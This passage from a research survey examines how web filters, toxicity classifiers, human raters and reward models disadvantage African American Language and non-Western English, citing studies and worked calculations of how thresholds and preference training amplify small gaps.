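Filters also disadvantage English text from Asia. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites on which the owners describe themselves, and worked out the country of 6.5 million of them from the places they mention. The team then ran ten language and quality filters on a page from each site. When they removed roughly the 5% of pages that scored lowest on CLD2, a language identifier, pages from East Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe.

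Part of this gap comes from subject matter. Nearly 30% of the East Asian sites belonged to a group about products and equipment, which scored poorly everywhere. But after the team controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identifiers. The team found two reasons in the paragraphs that the tools had marked as non-English. Some were in English but full of local names of people, places and products. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or offered a translation.

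Lucy and colleagues chose not to measure race, because few people state it on the web pages in the study and guessing it could introduce errors. An Asian American blogger in California would count as North American in their data. They also studied only pages that one language identifier had already rated as probably English, so their findings don't cover the pages it rejected.

### Toxicity classifiers

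A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or acceptable, then estimates the probability that a new text is toxic. The Dolma classifier, for example, learned from Jigsaw, a public collection of labelled comments. Words and phrases common in the toxic examples raise a text's score wherever they appear, so a page that quotes racist language to condemn it can score as high as the original. If raters have labelled ordinary AAL as offensive, the classifier will learn to do the same.

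*How AI Fails* (2025), a paper about a teaching tool, compares a toxicity model's scores for sentences that have the same meaning in African American Language (AAL) and mainstream English. The model scores the AAL versions as more toxic. Deas and colleagues likewise found that toxicity filters scored AAL web pages as less suitable for keeping.

Stranisci and Hardmeier again found no racial penalty for named people. The Dolma classifier flagged 0.3% of the mentions of both Western and post-colonial men, and slightly more of the mentions of Western women (0.9%) than of post-colonial women (0.7%). A classifier may well react to dialect and still treat names in mainstream prose alike. Results for one classifier are also weak evidence about another, since profanity-check, the tool used for an earlier corpus called The Pile, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

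### Quality classifiers

OpenAI used a quality classifier to select web pages for GPT-3, and Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. As good examples they took equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, the collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. A random sample of Common Crawl served as the bad examples. The classifier then calculates

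P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))

where xⱼ records how often the word or two-word phrase j appears in the text, wⱼ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and b is a constant. Phrases more typical of the good examples get positive weights and those more typical of the random web pages get negative ones. Nothing in the formula represents accuracy, usefulness or good writing.

Gururangan and colleagues applied the classifier to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They first looked at content and style in 10,000 opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A short personal account of trouble with a landlord would score poorly on style and length, whatever its dialect.

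The classifier doesn't penalise writing about race as such. It gave a score of 0.99 to an article on the football player Colin Kaepernick and his protest against police brutality and racial inequality, but 0.001 to a chatty interview with a student about to graduate. This suggests that professional news coverage of a community has the style the classifier scores highly, while the community's own informal writing often does not.

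The team then compared schools and found higher scores in urban areas, at larger schools, and in areas with more expensive homes and more adults with degrees. Each effect was modest. The average score was one point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

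In an additional analysis, the team added the racial composition of each school. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect once the other factors were taken into account. The share of Asian students had a positive effect, perhaps because it is correlated with home values. This is evidence against a separate racial penalty in this kind of writing, but it doesn't rule out a racial gap. American neighbourhoods are segregated by race and differ in wealth and education, so a filter that favours text from wealthy, educated areas can still keep less text from Black and Hispanic students. School newspaper articles are also likely to contain little AAL, as teachers help to shape some of them.

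The filter's quality scores did not match other measures of quality. News sites that fact-checkers consider unreliable scored as high as reliable ones, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama scored lower than fan fiction.

Later work suggests that filters don't simply reward formal prose. Lucy and colleagues found that almost all quality filters scored individuals' websites higher than organisations' websites, whose text was often shorter and more repetitive. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that classifiers of this kind improve a model by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't necessarily resemble the good examples. They can also pick up irrelevant features such as length. If the benefit comes from removing junk, developers may be able to keep much more informal writing without losing that benefit.

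### A test of 16 filters

Deas and colleagues compared 16 filters on AAL and mainstream text. Most were classifiers of the types described above. One used perplexity, which here means how badly a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a text. Others used a large language model to rate a text's quality or educational value, or imitated such ratings.

For the first experiment, the team drew pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus. They selected pages that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. To compare the filters on a common scale, they subtracted each filter's average score and divided by its standard deviation. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower scores on average, which makes those pages more likely to be removed.

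Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing. This is surprising because Wikipedia's style is formal, but these filters may have kept pages because of their subject. Much of the text that the dialect classifier labels AAL consists of rappers' names, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based classifier favours pages about music and bands.

The same weakness affects the main result, because when raters checked C4 texts with similarly high AAL probabilities, they saw AAL features in fewer than a third. Many of the pages in the experiment may therefore have been lists of search terms, which a good filter should remove. The AAL pages were also about 35% shorter on average, and greater length alone raises many quality scores. The finding that 13 of 16 filters disfavour these pages is sound, but it is uncertain how much of that is due to dialect.

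The second experiment used text that is more reliably AAL: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip-hop lyrics, and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than either of the other sources, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Deas and colleagues note that the transcripts contain few of the distinctive words found in lyrics and tweets. The results are fairly good news for anyone who wants a system to understand everyday AAL, since everyday speech seems to pass the filters more easily than performance. However, the experiment did not include conversations in mainstream English for comparison.

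### How a threshold enlarges a gap

Even a small difference in average scores can have a large effect on which texts are kept, depending on where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose the scores of two groups of texts, A and B, each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and B's average is half a standard deviation lower. To keep 10% of A, the developer must set the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above A's average. That is 1.78 standard deviations above B's average, so only about 3.7% of B is kept.

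| Share of A kept | Share of B kept | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.1 |

If a collection starts with a million texts from A and a thousand from B, the 10% threshold leaves 100,000 from A and 37 from B. B's share falls from 0.1% to 0.037%, although many texts in B score higher than the average text in A. Repeating the best-scoring texts, as in the Olmo 3 example where the top 5% appear seven times, widens the gap.

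Filters applied in sequence can also compound each other. If C4's block list were applied before the quality filter and their errors were unrelated, about 9.2% of all texts and 2.4% of AAL texts would pass both. The errors probably overlap, since lyrics with listed words may also score low on quality, which would make the combined loss smaller. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters only one at a time and noted that real pipelines combine them.

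The half standard deviation is an illustration, and real scores are rarely normally distributed. An outsider would need a commercial system's filters and thresholds to calculate the actual loss. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about both. The report on Google's Gemma models, for instance, mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content.

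### The case for filtering

Unfiltered web text contains pornography, spam and a great deal of racist abuse. The C4 list removed slurs, and Deas and colleagues' raters found more stereotyped and inappropriate AAL texts in the version without the list. The raters hardly agreed on which texts these were, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The list was also easy to evade. Raters judged 28.9% of the remaining AAL texts inappropriate for a model to generate, and many of these contained misspelt swear words or words with asterisks.

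Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that target harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a Wikipedia-based quality filter that removed about 15% of sentences but kept roughly 90% of those that other tools had flagged as harmful. Such a filter could remove informal writing while keeping racist text that is well written.

Human readers would often keep text that filters flag. Stranisci and colleagues showed 500 sentences to two linguistics students, who wanted to keep 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged, including a critic's remark about a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. This percentage can't be applied to flagged text in general, because there were only two readers and the sample deliberately over-represented cases where the automated systems disagreed. The students also wanted to remove some sentences that every filter had passed, including sexual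 advertisements that they considered racially objectifying.

Removing too much text can also reduce safety. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce toxicity but worse at recognising it. A system trained on little racist language may fail to detect when a user is being abused. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, which weakens the argument for strict quality thresholds, but it does not establish that models are equally resilient to racist text.

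A strict filter removes more abuse than a lenient one, which leaves more for later stages of training to correct, but it also removes more AAL, more discussion of racism and more English from outside the main English-speaking countries. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text in the pretraining data without removing it, and used the information later when applying its safety policy.

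## How raters label dialect, offence and safety

Developers use human labels to train toxicity classifiers and to check whether a conversational system's replies are safe. To produce the labels, a developer selects texts, writes instructions and recruits raters. Each text typically receives three to five judgments, and the most common one usually becomes its label.

Racial bias can enter at every step of labelling. A developer who finds texts by searching for offensive words will collect many from communities that use those words casually. If the instructions don't say who wrote a text, raters have to guess whether a word is an insult or a greeting. Few raters in the pool may know the dialect, and a majority vote corrects a mistake only when most raters don't make it. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a text. The majority is then wrong 10.4% of the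 time. If the text is in a dialect that 60% of the pool misreads, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, more often than a single rater.

### Toxicity labels and African American Language

In African American Language (AAL), "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday", and speakers don't consider it toxic. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave the AAL sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the mainstream one 6%. The raters who labelled Perspective's training data saw each text without any information about its author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) gave this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, which investigated whether such scores originate with the raters.

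Sap and colleagues studied two sets of tweets. In the smaller set, at least three crowd workers had marked each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the larger one, five workers had marked each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used a Twitter-based dialect classifier to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American Language (AAL). This probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller set and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. The correlation with "hate speech" was slightly negative, so the raters tended to treat AAL as rude rather than hateful.

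One common swear word could have produced the whole correlation, so the team recalculated it without the tweets containing each word in turn. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was in the larger set, where the correlation between AAL and the label "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing a reclaimed spelling of the n-word. The check doesn't rule out that several words together produced the correlations.

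Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and looked at its false alarms. Of the tweets that raters had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set marked 46.3% of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the label "abusive" in the larger set, the figures were 26.0% and 4.5%. Overall accuracy did not reveal this gap. On the smaller set, it was higher for AAL (94.3%) than for white-aligned tweets (87.5%). Raters had marked over three-quarters of all tweets in that set as offensive, and a still larger share of the AAL ones, so a classifier that nearly always labels AAL tweets offensive will usually agree with the raters.

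Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, so this test did not depend on guessed dialect. The classifier trained on the smaller set gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets, and the team assumed that neither group's tweets were more offensive on average.

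### The same pattern in five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They applied the classifiers to samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAL and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table gives one label from each dataset and the share of tweets that received it.

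| Who labelled the training data | Label | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's two authors, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| The dataset's authors | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

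The largest gap came from a dataset that Davidson had helped to build. The activists' labels did no better than those of the two academics, although the comparison is imperfect because the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search. Most of the racist examples in both of these datasets were anti-Muslim, and the classifiers trained on them hardly ever detected racism of any kind.

Some of the gap may reflect real differences in vocabulary. The reclaimed spelling of the n-word appeared fifteen times as often in the AAL tweets as in the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on the US crowd workers' labels marked 57.8% of these AAL tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, which makes sense for a word whose meaning depends on the speaker. But among tweets containing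 a common insult for women, the classifier trained on the partly Venezuelan labels marked 7.4% of the AAL tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

Nobody had labelled the test tweets, so Davidson and colleagues could not tell which flags were mistakes. They also suspected that keyword searches had skewed the training data before raters saw it. One dataset began with a search for thousands of terms from Hatebase, and the terms common in AAL brought in far more tweets than the rest.

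### Telling raters about the author

Rater instructions are probably the easiest part of labelling to change. In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions, with five judgments per tweet under each set. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, as estimated by the classifier, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table shows how often workers in each group answered "yes" for AAL tweets.

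| What the raters saw | Offensive to you | Offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the tweet-only group were statistically significant except the small one between 26.9% and 23.2%.

The information may have helped raters understand the tweets, but they also read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the race version included worked examples with the expected answers. Raters may simply have followed the hint. Sap and colleagues mention that people may also have adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The study had no independent standard for which tweets were offensive, so some of the drop could come from raters excusing real insults. The team didn't train a classifier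 on the new labels to see whether its false alarms fell.

### What raters believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to judge 15 posts: five in AAL, five expressing anti-Black views and five that merely contained swearing. The participants also answered questionnaires about their politics and attitudes, including an established scale of racist beliefs.

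Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

The results for AAL were much weaker. People with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAL posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity predicted how offensive people found the posts. In a larger test of 571 posts and 173 raters, conservatives rated AAL posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The association between conservatism and racism ratings was more than twice as strong for posts containing the reclaimed spelling of the n-word.

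Contrary to what the team expected, Black and white raters did not differ in their ratings of AAL posts in either test. Sap and colleagues point out that opinions of AAL vary among Black Americans and that many other people now use it online. Adding more Black raters therefore may not lead to more favourable labels for AAL. The team suggests including raters who speak AAL or who understand that its vocabulary is not toxic in itself.

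The researchers also compared the raters' judgments with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people with strong racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

### When few raters are Black

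*Social Bias Frames*, a 2020 dataset of social media posts and the stereotypes they imply, had raters who were 82% white and 4% Black. If three raters are drawn at random for each post, the chance of including at least one Black rater is

1 − 0.96³ = 0.115

and the chance that at least two of the three are Black is

3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ = 0.0047

Black raters would therefore have no say on 88.5% of the posts and could decide the outcome by themselves on fewer than one in 200. The next table repeats the calculation for five raters per post and for a pool that is 13% Black, roughly the same share as in the US population.

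| Black share of pool | Raters per post | At least one Black rater | Black majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 | 11.5% | 0.47% |
| 4% | 5 | 18.5% | 0.06% |
| 13% | 3 | 34.1% | 4.6% |
| 13% | 5 | 50.2% | 1.8% |

Adding raters makes it more likely that at least one Black rater sees a post, but less likely that Black raters form the majority. Proportional recruitment does little to change this. Developers can also set quotas, weight votes or keep raters' disagreements in the data. Some raters label far more posts than others, so the actual figures for *Social Bias Frames* may differ.

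A vote loses more when the groups of raters disagree about the text. The results of Sap and colleagues suggest that it would lose little on AAL posts, where Black and white raters gave similar answers, and more on anti-Black posts.

Datasets often have no raters at all from smaller ethnic groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the raters of eight datasets, two of which have no figures on ethnicity. In PRISM, 68.5% of the 1,303 raters were white, 9.0% were Black and 12 people were Middle Eastern, the most reported for any dataset on the list. None reports more than 30 Indigenous or Pacific Islander raters.

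### Judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe

Most of this research uses social media posts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead collected judgments on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The smaller of its two collections, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, nearly 22% of them on racial topics. The team recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of race and age group, and had each person judge the final reply in all 350 conversations. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe".

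The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks could skew a pool if they exclude a larger share of one group. The team removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 white, 5 of 26 Asian, 3 of 16 multiracial and none of the 22 Latino raters. The remaining 104 were fairly balanced by race but less so by age, with 49 in the youngest group.

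To measure agreement within each racial group, Aroyo and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often pairs of raters disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same ratings by dividing each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone outside the group. A result above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders, which suggests a shared view.

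| Group | Raters | Agreement within group (α) | Within-group agreement divided by agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 22 | 0.215 | 1.139 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 1.063 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.916 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.872 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.908 |

Agreement was low both within and between groups. Black raters agreed with each other (0.193) only slightly more than with everyone else (0.181). To test whether these differences could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and recalculated the ratio of agreement within each group to agreement with outsiders. Only the ratio for Latino raters was unlikely to be due to chance. Age and gender made no significant difference by themselves.

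Differences were larger between groups defined by both race and gender. The ratio was 1.262 for white men, 1.196 for Latina women and 1.130 for Black women, but 0.752 for white women and 0.540 for Asian women. Some of these groups were tiny, with nine white men and nine Asian women. After a correction for the number of tests, only the ratio for white men remained significant. Age may account for part of the pattern, since *GRASP* lists 18 of the 25 white raters in the oldest group and 13 of the 23 Black raters in the youngest. This is uncertain, however, because the age totals in *GRASP* don't match those in the DICES paper.

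The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. White raters were among the least consistent by alpha, yet they agreed most when Aroyo and colleagues counted how many raters in each group chose the group's most popular answer. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". People who usually give the same answer will often agree, and alpha discounts that kind of agreement.

The crowd's majority verdict also differed from the label given by Google's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. The majority vote of a diverse pool was therefore much more lenient than the experts. Neither verdict is automatically correct, but a developer who trained on one rather than the other would get a noticeably different system.

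*GRASP* measures how much a group's members agree, but not what they agree on. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked instead for conversations that split raters into opposing camps, and tested whether race explained the split. They used both DICES collections (only the questions about bias), a large set of social media comments gathered by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, and the posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*. Race had a significant effect in all of these except the *Annotators with Attitudes* posts.

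The effects in DICES were small. On a scale from −1 to +1, the value for Black raters was −0.043 in DICES-350 and +0.091 in the larger collection, which had only 11 Black raters. The change of sign is hard to interpret because, by the formula that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos print, a positive value means that a group is divided internally, while their explanation gives that meaning to a negative one. They also kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. More usefully, they estimate that reliability improves up to about 20 raters per text and little after that. With the usual three to five, researchers often cannot tell a divided public from a few unusual individuals.

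### Group averages and individual judgments

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) found clearer racial differences in their POPQUORN dataset. In their study, 262 people, chosen to match the US population in sex, age and race, rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. For the same comments, Black raters gave scores 0.29 points higher than white raters and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters. Asian raters' scores fell between the Black and white averages. Pei and Jurgens concluded that a classifier trained on white people's labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people. Recruiting more Black raters to stop a classifier from flagging harmless AAL could therefore make it stricter about Reddit comments in general.

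Pei and Jurgens also noticed that white raters' average scores correlated better with the comments' original labels (0.66) than Black or Asian raters' averages did (about 0.4). They took this as a sign that the original raters were mostly white. A simpler explanation is that a representative American sample contains many more white people, and averaging over more people reduces noise, which raises the correlation regardless of who made the original labels.

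Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, warn against applying such averages to individuals, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. They trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would rate comments from Kumar's collection, then added a component for the person's demographic group. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. Using the real groups didn't improve the predictions significantly compared with using random groups or none.

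This is weaker evidence about race than it may seem, because Orlikowski and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but not race. Their basic model was also already trained on each person's other ratings. If those ratings show that someone is strict, adding that person's group may do little to improve the model's predictions. Group membership could still help predict the ratings of a new rater whose habits are unknown.

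Even when two groups differ on average, knowing a rater's group may be little help in predicting that person's scores. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of one point, the gap of 0.29 points would mean that a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But if 30% of white raters' scores passed the cut-off for "offensive", about 41% of Black raters' scores would. Over thousands of comments, that difference could noticeably change what a classifier learns.

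The size of the gap in POPQUORN is in doubt. Pei and Jurgens accounted for differences between comments but not for differences between individual raters, each of whom scored about 50 comments. Their analysis therefore treated 50 scores from one strict person much like scores from 50 people. A representative sample of 262 includes only 30 to 35 Black raters, so a few strict ones could shift their average. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the ratings in *Who and What?*, allowing for each rater's general strictness, and found that no demographic characteristic, including race, had a clear effect by itself. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so this does not prove that race made no difference.

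The remaining effects came mostly from the wording of the comments, along with two cases in which different people reacted differently to particular wording. For instance, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Maurer and colleagues cite earlier work by Savannah Larimore and colleagues, which found that differences by raters' race depended on whether a text contained the n-word or dealt with subjects such as police brutality. Such differences could largely disappear in an average over ordinary Reddit comments, but they would matter more for a system that has to handle conversations about race. For AAL, the relevant difference may be whether a rater speaks it. DICES and POPQUORN record raters' race but not whether they speak AAL.

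## What preference training does with dialect and race

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a conversational system. Researchers have tested whether this disadvantages African American Language (AAL), and whether training a system to avoid racist remarks also changes how it interprets words that may refer to race.

### How a small preference grows

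A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual formula for the probability that a rater will choose reply A over reply B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.2 for A gives 55%. The developer adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both does not change the probability.

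Suppose raters compare two replies to a tenant whose landlord keeps coming in. Both give the same good advice, one in African American Language and the other in mainstream American English, and 55% of the raters choose the mainstream one. A reward model that learns this preference accurately will score the mainstream reply 0.2 higher.

To train the system, the developer rewards it for high scores and subtracts a penalty for departing from the way it wrote before. The weight of this penalty is β. If training reaches the best possible balance between the two, the result is

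new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With a score gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds of the mainstream style relative to AAL become about 7.4 times what they were. The table shows the same calculation for a system that initially used both styles equally often.

| Raters who choose the mainstream reply | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | AAL replies after training |
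|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 55 | 1.8% |

So although 45% of the raters in the example preferred the AAL reply, the system would write in AAL only 12% of the time. The 12% is a theoretical end point, and developers often stop training before reaching it. A heavier penalty also weakens the effect. With a β of 1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, has the same theoretical end point and can magnify a preference in the same way.

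### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can rarely find out whose preferences a commercial system has learned. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models. The most informative publications were two research papers from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI's paper described 40 contractors. The figures Chalkidis quotes link 53% of them to Southeast Asia and 17% to the United States, and 75% were under 35. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers on sensitive content and on rankings of replies, which could exclude people who judge a dialect differently. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

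Chalkidis found no further information from OpenAI about its raters for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic says in later documents that it works with several data-labelling platforms, but it doesn't describe the workers. Google says in its report on the first Gemini models that it considered racial and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but it's unclear whether these included preference data. The survey ends in September 2025 and doesn't cover the newest models.

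Even if we knew who the raters were, we could not be sure what their choices mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often make up a preference on the spot. They found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Reward models and translated text

Researchers can test a finished reward model without knowing anything about its raters. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models, with about 2 to 20 billion parameters, on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse reply to each prompt. After the researchers removed items containing code, 1,843 prompts remained, written predominantly in mainstream English.

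The team then translated every prompt and reply into AAL using ten grammar rules, which make changes such as dropping "is" or adding a second negative, and ten spelling rules, which imitate pronunciation. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier checks of the method, AAL speakers had accepted the results of each grammar rule at least 91.4% of the time. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated respelled social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

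All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better reply when the text was translated into African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Mire and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen too little AAL in training. For the 13 models with public training data, a Twitter-based dialect classifier assigned the preference data an average AAL probability of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAL text written by people.

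The failures that Mire and colleagues print suggest another explanation. When the translated prompt asked for the partner's PIN, one model scored the reply "1234" above a polite refusal. The translation rules had changed the refusal throughout, producing phrases such as "deh owner of deh device", but left "1234" unchanged. In four of the eight printed failures, the worse reply was similarly short and the rules had changed little or nothing in it. Elsewhere the rules turned "euthanize" into "ufenize" and "ways to manage" into "wase to manned". A reward model that marks down such a reply may be reacting to the damaged spelling, as many AAL speakers would.

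The same problem affects the test of whether reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English. Mire and colleagues gave each model a prompt translated into AAL and compared its scores for a mainstream reply and one translated into AAL. All 17 models scored the mainstream reply higher, by a Cohen's d (the average difference in standard deviations) of 0.34 to 0.85. The gap averaged 0.57 with these prompts and 0.62 with mainstream ones, so the user's dialect made little difference to which reply scored higher. A system trained with these models would learn to answer in mainstream English, which fits the low rate of AAL features that De Timmerman and colleagues found in models' conversational turns.

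### Tests with text written by people

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly AAL tweets with a mainstream version of each. The preference for mainstream English largely disappeared on these pairs.

| Texts | Models scoring mainstream higher | Models scoring AAL higher | No clear difference | Average d in favour of mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated by rule | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
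| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.07 |

Unnatural translation may therefore explain much of the apparent bias against AAL. But the human-written pairs are also a poor test. Tweets don't respond to a prompt, so the team had to leave the prompt empty, and nobody knows how that affects the scores. The three strongest preferences for AAL all came from models trained with direct preference optimization, whose scores the team had to calculate differently.

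The direction of translation may also matter, because original text may score better than a reworking of it. In the benchmark, the AAL text was the translation, whereas in most of the human-written pairs someone had rewritten an AAL original in mainstream English. A fairer test would need AAL speakers to write both prompts and replies, and to say which reply they prefer. Mire and colleagues call for such a dataset.

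*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested whether ten newer reward models score the same answer differently when the question is written in AAL. It used about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAL speakers had rewritten, and paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the gaps were small (a d of at most 0.25) and their direction depended on the task. Answers to programming problems scored higher after the mainstream version, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher after the AAL version.

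Even a consistent gap of this kind might not affect users. Preference training compares replies to the same prompt, so if every reply to an AAL question scored 0.2 points lower, the differences between the replies would stay the same. Harm would arise if the question's dialect changed which reply scored highest, and Yang's experiment did not test that.

Yang also found a disadvantage that exists before preference training begins. Nine base models, which had only been through pretraining, assigned the average token in the AAL versions a probability about 1.75 times lower, a difference of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale. The instruction-tuned versions of these models solved 3.1 percentage points fewer of the problems in AAL. Randomly changing letters in the mainstream questions, or translating them into other languages, lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Yang didn't train any models, so the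 study can't show how much each stage contributed to the final gap.

Some of the best evidence that models favour mainstream English comes from tests of finished systems. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 real AAL tweets. Each model was given the beginning of a tweet and chose between two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured a mainstream continuation over an equally fluent AAL one. Grammatical features, particularly double negatives such as "ain't nobody", triggered the preference most strongly.

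The AAL here is genuine, which removes the main objection to the translated benchmark. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which artificial AAL led researchers to underestimate the effects of dialect. However, Google's Gemini wrote the mainstream versions, and language models may predict another model's prose more easily than a person's. The experiment also didn't compare the systems before and after preference training.

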